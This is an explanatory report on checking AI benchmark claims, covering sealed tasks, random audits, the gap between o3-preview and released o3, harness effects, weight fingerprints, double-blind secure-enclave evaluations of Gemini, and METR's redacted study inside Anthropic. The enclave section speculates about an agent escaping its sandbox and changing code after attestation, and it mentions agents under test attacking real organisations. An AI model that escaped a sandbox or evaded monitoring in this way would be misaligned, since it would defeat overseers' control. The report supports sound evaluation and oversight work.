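It also doesn't prove that the custodian ran the model on the sealed files. The developer could check this by comparing the released task with its server logs, but under zero data retention it has no logs. The custodian could also seal the transcripts of its runs, which would at least stop it from rewriting them afterwards.

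Commitments can also protect the grading. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) propose a commit-and-reveal system for tests in which one model grades another's answers. The grader puts a salted hash of its score on a blockchain before the identity of the model that wrote the answer is revealed. After the reveal, the grader submits the score and the salt, and a program on the blockchain checks that they match the hash, so the grader can't change the score to favour a particular model.

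Their evidence that graders do this is thin. Seven models graded three models' answers to 58 questions, with and without the names. Of the 18 grader-author pairings, two showed a significant difference on subjective questions and one on factual questions. Chance alone would produce about one in each group. The system could still be useful for tasks that people grade by judgement, such as the evaluation designs in METR's TH2 tasks, but it seals only the scores, not the task files.

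### Letting chance choose the sample

A custodian that has sealed every task can still choose which ones to open, and it has good reason to open the best ones. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) propose a remedy called NoCherry in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. Two of the three also worked on PeerBench.

The custodian first seals each task with a salted hash and registers the list with several independent servers. A public network that neither the custodian nor its auditors control issues a new random number every three seconds. A number issued a few seconds after the custodian signs the list determines which tasks it must open. If the custodian fails to open one of them, that task counts as faulty. Anyone can repeat the calculation later. The choice is fair as long as one of the required servers and most of the random-number network are honest.

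If each faulty task has a probability p of being in the sample and there are k faulty tasks, the chance of drawing at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Opening a random tenth of METR's suite would mean releasing 23 tasks. If 30% of the suite were faulty, the sample would almost certainly include some of the faulty tasks. If only five tasks were faulty, the chance of including at least one would be about 42%, and reviewers would still have to recognise the fault. The 23 tasks would also no longer be private, and replacing them would cost about $400,000 at the earlier illustrative price of $17,600 each. A custodian could avoid most of that cost by releasing the sample when it retires the suite, but errors would then be found too late to correct the scores while people were using them.

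A dishonest custodian could also register several versions of the same list and show only the most favorable draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of 1,000 items are bad, a 10% sample misses all of them 35% of the time. With five secret attempts, the chance that at least one sample misses them all rises to 88%. NoCherry therefore gives each audit a name agreed in advance, and an honest server accepts only one list under each name.

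The random draw covers only the tasks on the list, so a custodian could leave its worst tasks off, or register a well-made suite and run its models on a different one. Karamuk and colleagues rely on the organisation around the audit to establish that the list is complete. They have tested NoCherry only on local servers, and plan to use it first for a video benchmark whose test cases belong to several institutions.

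## OpenAI's o3: when the model tested was not the model released

A custodian can seal its task files so that readers can check them later, but not a closed model, because the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can change the model between the test and the release, and readers may not realise that a published score belongs to an older version. In December 2024, OpenAI announced record scores for o3. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, and outside testers measured much lower scores on it.

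### The scores in December and April

OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation to take part in the December announcement. The foundation tested o3 on 100 semi-private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, its first set of coloured-grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives scores of 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI chose both settings. ARC Prize estimates that the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger one $4,560.

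ARC Prize had verified these scores, but OpenAI got the 25.2% it announced for o3 on FrontierMath from a test it ran without Epoch AI.

When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was different from the one ARC Prize had tested, which the foundation now calls o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. (Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers.) At medium effort, the model returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted those as wrong. Even if all seven had been correct, the score would have been 60%, well below o3-preview's 75.7%.

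At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because there were too few answers. The earlier answers were also more accurate than the later ones. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus quotes ARC Prize's Mike Knoop, who blamed repeated timeouts and said the attempt had used up a budget of more than $50,000. Marcus objects that the public could not readily get the performance OpenAI had advertised. The incomplete run mostly supports him, because to match the lower December score the model would have had to solve about 46 of the 63 puzzles it never answered, and those were probably the harder ones.

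Epoch published its own FrontierMath result for the released o3 on 18 April. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports a score of about 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had announced.

### Why the scores fell

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview and that the product did not offer the computing power o3-preview had used. The released model could also read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other product uses.

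The training data had changed too. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, but said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. (ARC Prize's April post gives the share as 75% of the whole ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which would be much more; the December wording is more specific and probably right.) Training on the public training set doesn't expose the semi-private puzzles, but it may have made the model better at puzzles of this kind. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how many points the training added. Because all these changes happened at once, the difference between the two sets of scores doesn't show how much effect each one had.

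Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have tested o3 on FrontierMath with a more powerful harness, more computation, or a different set of problems. An early version of the test had 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. If OpenAI used the early version, a score of 25.2% means that o3 solved about 45 problems. If the larger set contained all 180, the December model would have scored at least 45/290, or 16%, on it, even if it had failed every new problem. Epoch may have published or dropped a few of the 180, which would lower that minimum a little, but the new problems probably don't explain the whole drop to 10%.

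The smaller o3-mini model had a similar gap. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives OpenAI's figure as over 32% and Epoch's as 11%. This second gap suggests that OpenAI's testing setup also accounted for some of the difference in o3's scores.

Later results for GPT-5 give an idea of how much computation can matter. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the model solved 29% of the problems in a single run, and 46% at least once in 32 runs. A developer can't turn all of that gain into a higher score, because it also has to pick the right answer from the 32 runs. But even a fairly good way of choosing would raise the score without changing the weights.

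OpenAI demonstrated an expensive prototype and later said that the product was different. None of this shows that it set out to deceive anyone. But because both models were called o3, a customer in April could look up o3's scores and find results for a model that was not for sale.

### What "the same model" has to cover

Two test results can differ even if the developer doesn't change the model's weights, so a claim that a test used the released model should cover five things.

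| Part | What it is | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set by training | OpenAI used different models for o3-preview and the released o3 |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the user's request | GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without the prompt its developer recommends |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model works before answering | The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium |
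| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, and filters outside the model | Government institutes test some models with these removed |
| Harness | The tools, memory and limits around the model | One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of an ARC-AGI-3 game |

A tester can also get the settings wrong. Epoch meant to run GPT-5 at high effort in its 32-run experiment, but a bug in its own software set the effort to medium. On Epoch's usual setup, the corrected high-effort score was 27%, compared with 25% at medium. The mistake hardly affected the conclusion, but it shows that a published result can describe the wrong setting even when the developer supplies the right model.

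Like the harness, the token budget is part of the test setup and may affect the score. When Epoch gave GPT-5 ten times the usual budget, its score rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 had reached the old limit on only 3% of the problems, so chance probably explains part of the gain.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. Its best scores were 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

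The Standard harness is deliberately plain and works the same way for every company's models. It lets a model carry notes from one move to the next, but the model has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter lets a model use memory features its developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and use compaction, which summarises a long conversation to fit in the model's working memory.

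| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. With both harnesses at high effort, the gap is 45 points instead of 37. Effort made a large difference on the Standard harness and almost none on the Provider Adapter. Oddly, the model did better on the Standard harness with effort set to none than to low. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run.

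OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

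OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products do. It obviously benefits from a higher score, but others can repeat the experiment on the public games. ARC Prize replies that a shared harness gives the fairest comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should be able to work with it. Both points seem right for different purposes. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, and the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores.

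Readers can easily lose track of those labels. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. Many reports compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

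Retained reasoning also makes it harder to keep a test secret. In OpenAI's own version, the harness sends the ID of the previous reply, and the server uses it to look up the earlier reasoning. The server must therefore store the reasoning at least until the next move. A custodian that requires zero data retention would need to make an exception or hold the reasoning on its own side in encrypted form.

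### Versions that outsiders test now

Government testers often ask for a version of a model that the public will never get. UK AISI asks for models without refusal training, and CAISI tested American models with their outer safeguards off. A model without refusal training has different weights from the released one, whereas switching off an outside filter doesn't change the weights. Testers should say in their published results which kind of version they had. They also have to test the version users will get, with all its safeguards on, to find out how well those safeguards work.

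Testing a model early can mean testing a different version from the one released, even when nobody wants that. In February 2025, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about a week before the model's release. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, so a tester that waited for the final checkpoint might not have time to finish before release.

METR's chart labels its 2026 entry for Claude Mythos Preview as an early version, so readers know that a later version may differ. METR's test suite can't show whether the later version is more capable, because the early version's time horizon of at least 16 hours was already at the limit of what the suite can measure reliably.

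The easiest remedy is a written statement from the developer, most naturally in the system card, the safety report published with a model. In it, the developer would identify the checkpoint each outsider tested and the one the company released, then list any differences in the prompt, effort, safeguards and harness. This would reveal every difference the developer knows about and is willing to admit, as OpenAI did with o3. It would not reveal a lie or an unnoticed mistake like Epoch's, though a false statement could be used against the company if an employee later contradicted it.

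### Repeating tasks after release

A custodian can also run some of the same tasks on the released model, as ARC Prize did with o3. This reveals large changes in performance, whatever their cause, but detecting small changes takes far more runs than most custodians can afford.

The UK institute's tests of two Mythos Preview checkpoints illustrate the difficulty. On a simulated company network, the earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven if both checkpoints were equally good. There were nine successes in 20 attempts, and the probability that the earlier checkpoint would get exactly k of them is

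P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probabilities for k = 0 to 3 add up to 18.5%. Equally uneven splits in the other direction are just as likely, so the total is 37%, or p = 0.37. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference significant. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes out of ten to reach it.

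Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to tell whether the two were equally good. The newer one's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 percentage points lower to 60 points higher than the older one's.

The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two true success rates and d is the difference between them. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For a change from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 15.7 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 390 independent runs for each version. Detecting a change from 50% to 70% takes only 94 runs for each version, but detecting a change from 50% to 55% takes almost 1,600.

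o3's puzzle score fell from 75.7% to 53%, a drop large enough that a test of about 70 puzzles would usually have detected it, so ARC Prize's 100 were enough. Doing 390 runs would be much harder for the UK institute, because each attempt on its network can use up to 100 million tokens, for a total of up to 39 billion per checkpoint.

Using the same tasks for both versions can reduce these numbers. The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success, but a model solves some tasks every time and others never. Suppose it always solves 40% of a suite, always fails another 40%, and solves the rest half the time. The random variation between runs is then a fifth of what the formula assumes. If the other version is about as consistent, 80 runs of each, instead of 390, might be enough.

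Repeating private tasks sends them to the developer's servers again. A custodian can avoid this by using public tasks for the comparison. Before Epoch AI trusted a hosting service with FrontierMath, it ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on public benchmarks through both that service and DeepSeek's own API, and found that the model performed equally well on each. This was a sensible check for a badly configured copy. It would be less convincing against a developer that wanted to hide a change, because the developer could make sure its new version still did well on well-known public tests.

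### Comparing short replies

To check only whether the model has changed, a custodian can use prompts much shorter than an agent task. For example, it could ask the unreleased model 1,000 times to name a city, save the answers, and do the same with the released model using the same settings. Two models with different weights will probably name different cities most often.

To check whether the difference is more than chance, the custodian first measures the difference between the two sets of answers, for example by adding up the differences in how often each city appears. It then mixes all 2,000 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 1,000, and measures the difference again, repeating this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a difference as large as the original one, the two versions are probably not identical.

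The same sample-size formula applies, but each observation is now a single word. If one version outputs "Paris" 50% of the time and the other 60%, about 390 answers from each will usually be enough to detect the difference, at very little cost. With many different prompts, the test can detect smaller changes.

This method could detect new weights, a compressed copy of the old weights or an edited system prompt, even when the model's scores on tasks barely change. It can't identify which of these happened, and with enough answers it would flag even a harmless edit to the system prompt. A custodian that gets a positive result would still have to repeat some tasks to find out whether the model had become more or less capable.

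The method would miss a change that affects only certain requests, such as questions about weapons, unless the prompts include such requests. A developer that recognised the test could also send its prompts to the old model and everyone else's prompts to the new one. If the outside testers had used a model without its usual refusals, the comparison might only find that known difference. The method's great advantage for a custodian is that it needs no private tasks, so it reveals nothing about them.

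### Signed fingerprints of the weights

The developer can run the model's weights through a hash function to produce a fingerprint, as a custodian can do with its task files. It then signs the fingerprint with a cryptographic key that only it holds, so it cannot later deny having issued the fingerprint. If it publishes one fingerprint before the outside test and another at release, readers can compare them to see whether the weights changed.

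With a closed model, outsiders receive the fingerprint but not the weight files, so they can't tell whether the server is running the weights that were fingerprinted. To check, they would need an inspector inside the company, or attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of what it is running. Without either, the fingerprint is mainly useful in a later investigation, when someone who obtained the files could check whether the company had told the truth.

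A fingerprint can also raise a false alarm. A developer may serve a compressed version of its model to save money, as Z.ai apparently did with GLM-5.2. The compressed model might behave almost exactly like the original, but its fingerprint would be completely different. The developer would have to publish a fingerprint for each version and explain how it made the compressed version from the original.

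The weights are also only one of the five parts. A developer could seal its system prompt and default settings with them, and the custodian could seal its own harness. For o3, two fingerprints would have confirmed that the weights had changed, which OpenAI disclosed anyway. They would not have shown how much of the 23-point drop came from the new weights and how much from the reduced computing power.

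## A trial in which neither side saw the other's secret

A secure enclave can produce the signed hardware report needed to back up a fingerprint of a model's weights, and it can keep a custodian's tasks hidden from the developer. In August 2026, Google announced that it had tested one of its closed models in such an enclave on two sets of secret prompts, without either side seeing the other's material.

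### A rehearsal in 2024

OpenMined, the non-profit that writes the software for these trials, first tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, using public material instead of real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes using GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's questions.

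Each organisation kept its material on its own server and offered a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, which both organisations read and approved. The organisations then sent the real model and data over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

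The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though the test involved only a public model and five rows of data. The total leaves out the time each organisation needed to get internal permission.

The researcher could see GPT-2's whole design, which did no harm because the design is public. A company would want to hide the design of an unreleased model, but an evaluator would not want to put its secret questions into a machine running code it couldn't read. OpenMined had not yet solved that problem.

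### How an enclave proves what it is running

A cloud company could in theory read everything in the memory of a computer it rents out. It could also run a different program from the one the customer sent, and return false results. An enclave makes both much harder.

*Double Blind Evals*, the paper by Trask and colleagues on the 2026 trial, describes the keys the chip uses. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a temporary key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

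This protects one customer from the cloud company, but a test involves two customers, who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a short program that takes both balances, returns only the name of the richer one and deletes everything else. If both have read the program and can confirm that the enclave is running it, they can safely send it their balances.

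To confirm this, they need to know about all the software in the enclave, not just the short program. As the machine starts, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. These hashes are called measurements. If someone had altered the operating system to copy every balance to an outside address, its measurement would have been different.

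The chip signs the measurements in an attestation report. Each party supplies a random number that the report must include, so nobody can reuse an old report. The enclave also creates a new encryption key pair at startup and puts the public key in the report. This ties each party's encrypted connection to the enclave that the report describes, so another machine cannot pass off the report as its own.

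A measurement identifies a piece of software but doesn't show what it does. To learn that, the parties need reproducible builds, in which the same public source code always produces exactly the same file. An auditor can then read the source, build the file and compare its hash with the one in the report. The parties can leave this work to others, because one honest auditor who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

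Each party checks the report for itself and sends nothing unless every measurement matches. Both parties must approve the test code before the enclave runs it, and they choose in advance who receives the results. One party has to rent the machine, but its only special power is to switch the enclave off.

### Approving code with hidden parts

The millionaires can both read their whole program, but a developer and an evaluator each want to hide some of their code from the other, even though the other has to approve it. The developer's inference code, the software that runs its model, contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's code may reveal how it judges answers.

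Trask and colleagues' solution relies on secret code being made up of ordinary operations. A language model mostly multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers, using functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. The secret is which operations the developer chose and how it combined them. The developer can black out the lines that reveal this, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that they call only functions on an agreed allowlist. The list can include a function that adds two arrays but not one that opens a network connection. The evaluator can then approve lines it hasn't read, because they can't send its prompts out.

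An evaluator can hide code in the same way. If the scorer for the bookshop task ran in an enclave, the custodian could black out the rule about orders of exactly £50, and the developer could still confirm that the hidden lines only compared numbers.

Hidden code can still influence the results that leave by the approved route. A scorer with access to the weights could in principle encode some of those weights in the decimal places of a score, using only arithmetic. The two sides would therefore also have to agree on the format of the results and keep them short.

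### The trial on Gemini

Google used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for the trial. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first with prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts. PySyft, OpenMined's software, handled the approvals and the exchange of files.

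"Frontier-class" is a generous description of the model. Flash Lite is a small, cheap version of Gemini 2.5, and Google DeepMind had declared it ready for large-scale commercial use in July 2025, more than a year before announcing the trial. The trial therefore didn't test the procedure on an unreleased model, where secrecy matters most to a developer.

The MLCommons prompts came from the unused reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat models. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says the benchmark covers conversations with users who are malicious or vulnerable and have at most moderate knowledge of the subject. The reserve prompts in the trial covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons had them written under strict confidentiality agreements.

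The enclave was a single virtual machine on Google Cloud with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor and an Intel processor that encrypted its memory. Google sent the model's weights into it. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them and decrypted the model's replies, which its own staff then judged. In the general design, the enclave returns only overall scores to the evaluator, but in this trial AVERI received the replies themselves. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

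Singapore's prompts were meant to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues say little more about that evaluation.

Their paper doesn't give the scores for either evaluation, the number of prompts, the running time or the exact version of the model. MLCommons has graded other companies' models on AILuminate, including "Very Good" for Claude 3.5 Haiku and "Good" for GPT-4o, but the paper gives no grade for Gemini. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 59,624 prompts across the whole AILuminate family, so the trial could have used anything from a handful to thousands.

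The paper is still useful as a report on whether the procedure works. But its claim that an enclave slows computing by less than 5% comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which sells the chips, not from the trial. The paper reports no comparison between public prompts run in the enclave and the same prompts run through Google's ordinary API, which would have shown how much slower the enclave was and whether the model gave similar answers.

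Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the hardware does. That fits the 2024 pilot, but they give no figures for how long either took in 2026.

### Where the trial fell short of the design

Google did not manage to run the model using only open-source components, because its engineers would have had to replace too much proprietary code. As a result, nobody could inspect all of the code or check it against an allowlist. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

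This gap is serious because some of the code that AVERI couldn't check may have handled its decrypted prompts. A measurement could show that the code hadn't changed, but not that it was harmless. The model server used a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, instead of a network connection. That makes a leak less likely, but AVERI couldn't rule one out because it couldn't read all the code.

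The operating system had a similar problem. Its source code is public, Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so an outsider can't reproduce the exact file. An evaluator can confirm that the enclave is running an official build, but has to rely on Google and the outside validators for assurance that the build matches the public source.

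Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the paper's general design, each party checks the report for itself and doesn't have to trust a central service. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the trial required more trust in Google.

Enclaves normally rely on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the customer. That is often a reasonable assumption, because the cloud company has little interest in the customer's data. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, and AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from it. Google's own services were also part of the verification path, so it might not have needed Intel's help to cheat.

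In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Google researchers Isaac, Messing and Lum write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is too strong for this trial. It would be more accurate to say that Google could not see the prompts while running the model normally, and would probably have had to tamper with the system to get them.

That is still a real improvement on the contracts and no-logging promises that Google had relied on. A company can break such a promise by accident, if an engineer forgets to turn off a log or a training team collects the wrong folder. The enclave makes such accidents much less likely, though it protects less well against a company that sets out to steal the prompts.

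### The trust that remains

Some of these gaps are specific to the trial, but others would remain in a better version. The table lists whom an evaluator in AVERI's position has to trust.

| Who | What the evaluator trusts them to do | What would reduce the need for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and Nvidia | Keep the chips' secret keys safe and write sound firmware | Refusing chips with outdated firmware |
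| Google as cloud provider | Build the operating system from the public source, and sign and verify reports honestly | Reproducible builds and an independent verifier |
| Google as model owner | Put no leak in the uninspected code, and load the model it named | Code that passes the allowlist check, and a signed hash of the weights |
| OpenMined | Write PySyft without serious faults | More outside review of its code |

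Trust in the chip makers is the hardest to remove. Nobody outside Intel can rebuild the lowest layers of its software from source. Trask and colleagues point out that this software is the same for every user of the hardware, so a cloud operator can't alter it for one victim. That protects against a targeted attack but not against a fault in every chip. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by inferring secrets from signs such as timing (side-channel attacks) and by deliberately causing hardware errors.

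Using another company's cloud would separate the two roles that Google played. The 2024 pilot did this with Azure, where Microsoft and Nvidia provided the attestation services. But Google would have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre, where only the enclave's encryption would protect them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars and that stolen weights could be a national security risk, so a company may restrict access even among its own staff. An independent verifier would be easier for developers to accept because it never needs the weights.

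Readers of a published score would also have to trust AVERI, because its staff judged the replies outside the enclave. The attestation report covers how the model produced its replies but not whether the judgements were fair. Every organisation in the trial had staff among the paper's co-authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on the trial.

### What testing agents would require

AILuminate prompts suit an enclave well because the model only has to read text and reply. An agent also needs files, tools and somewhere to run commands.

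The custodian could keep the task environment on its own machine and put only the model in the enclave. The harness and the model would exchange messages over an encrypted connection that the developer couldn't read. This is probably the easiest way to adapt the method, because the model's side would hardly change. But the custodian would receive every reply from the model, so the developer would have to let much more than a final score leave the enclave.

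Keeping everything in the enclave would allow tighter control of the results, but it conflicts with the rule that both parties approve all code before it runs. An agent writes new code as it works, so nobody can approve it in advance. The two sides would instead have to approve a sandbox and rely on it to contain whatever the agent wrote. For one of the UK institute's cyber ranges, they would also have to measure and check many virtual machines with different operating systems.

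Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could make tests of advanced cyber abilities safer. They suggest that if a model tried to change its harness, weights or sandbox, the measurements would no longer match and the machine would stop. This is doubtful given their own explanation of attestation, in which the system measures each layer as it loads. They warn that an administrator who can log in might change the code after the enclave has signed its report, and a model that escaped its sandbox might be able to do the same. To catch that, the system would have to keep measuring itself during the run and distinguish an escape from the changes the agent was supposed to make.

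Internet access would create another way for secret tasks to leak. An agent might paste part of a task into a search engine, which would then have a copy. A custodian could provide stored copies of some web pages instead of internet access, but this would make the test less realistic.

Long runs are also harder on a machine that nobody can log in to. METR often has to restart runs because its own systems fail. An enclave destroys its memory key when it stops, so a crash could lose hours of work unless the software had saved its progress securely. The parties would also need to approve a whole suite at once, because approving METR's roughly 1,000 runs one by one, at 28 minutes each, would take about 470 hours.

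The developer would no longer see what its model was doing. The arrangement is designed to ensure this, but a developer might reasonably want to monitor a powerful agent after the summer's incidents, in which agents under test attacked real organisations. Either the custodian would have to monitor the agent alone, or the two sides would have to agree on an alarm that alerted the developer without revealing the task.

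The largest models would also need many more machines. According to Trask and colleagues, leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 GPUs like the one in the trial, and running the model would take more. The GPUs would need encrypted connections, and every machine would need its own attestation. The report on the 2024 pilot warned that even the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about a model's design.

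FrontierMath might be a good next step, since the model only needs to run short Python programs. If OpenAI had been willing to put GPT-5.2 Pro in an enclave, Epoch AI could have tested the model on its 20 withheld problems without sending them to OpenAI in readable form. NIST plans to use lessons from its work with OpenMined to help write voluntary standards, but has not committed to testing agents this way.

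### Proving which file ran, and which file customers get

An enclave can prove that a particular file of weights ran during a test, but only if the software records the file's hash. The measurements that Trask and colleagues describe stop at the application, so they don't cover the weights, which arrive later as data. The approved program could hash the weights when they arrive and include the hash in a signed result, but the paper doesn't describe this step. AVERI may therefore have had to trust Google about which model it was testing.

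The model's name alone does not identify which version the trial used. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists a preview version from June 2025, and its *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Sep 2025)* lists another that Google released that September. The trial could have used either of these or the version Google declared ready in July.

A signed hash would also stop a developer from quietly testing many versions of a model and announcing only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, and published only the best one. In an enclave, the evaluator has to approve each test and could use the hashes to count the different versions the developer submitted.

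None of this shows what the developer runs after the test. Even if Google had published a signed hash from the trial, a customer who used Gemini the next day would reach one of Google's ordinary servers, which might run a different file or add safety filters that the enclave lacked. Such filters would matter a great deal for a safety benchmark such as AILuminate.

To close this gap, Google would have to serve its customers from enclaves too, and the customers' software would have to compare the hash with the published one each time it connected. Customers would also depend on the same proprietary code and Google-run verification as AVERI did.

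A cheaper check would combine the enclave with the comparison of short replies described earlier. An evaluator could collect one set of answers from the model in the enclave and another from the public version, then collect new answers from the public version every week at little cost.

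## Results the public cannot check: METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Nearly all the secrets in METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic belonged to the developer, whereas in Google's enclave trial the same year, the evaluator had prompts to hide from the developer. METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR published the rest of the report on 5 November.

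The question matters because a company whose AI helps build better AI could reach dangerous abilities suddenly, with little time to check each new model. To answer it, METR needed to know how Anthropic trains its models, how the unreleased ones score and how much work its researchers hand over to AI. METR couldn't learn this by running private tasks on public models.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

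METR got most of what it asked for. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in his newsletter thezvi, the material included scores for internal models, staff surveys, and data on training, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews did not cover the most sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and discussing data. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

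In return, Anthropic had a redaction right, the contractual power to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. It could also freely publish its broad conclusions about risk. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's text, mentions a table of important evidence that separates what METR could discuss from what it could not.

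METR distinguishes between sharing its conclusions and sharing its evidence. Suppose the custodian of the bookshop task announces that an agent is too unreliable to handle postage. If the developer can't block the announcement, customers at least learn what the custodian thinks. To judge for themselves, they would also need evidence such as the transcripts and the result of each run. METR says its Anthropic report doesn't achieve this second kind of openness, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than it should.

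METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's weighing of ambiguous material that they can't see. If Anthropic had instead removed a few clear measurements, readers would only have to trust METR to report them honestly.

### A finding that depends on the missing pages

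METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate was also very uncertain.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic has committed to taking precautions before AI speeds up its research past a set threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point where the company fits two years of progress into one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely. In August, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

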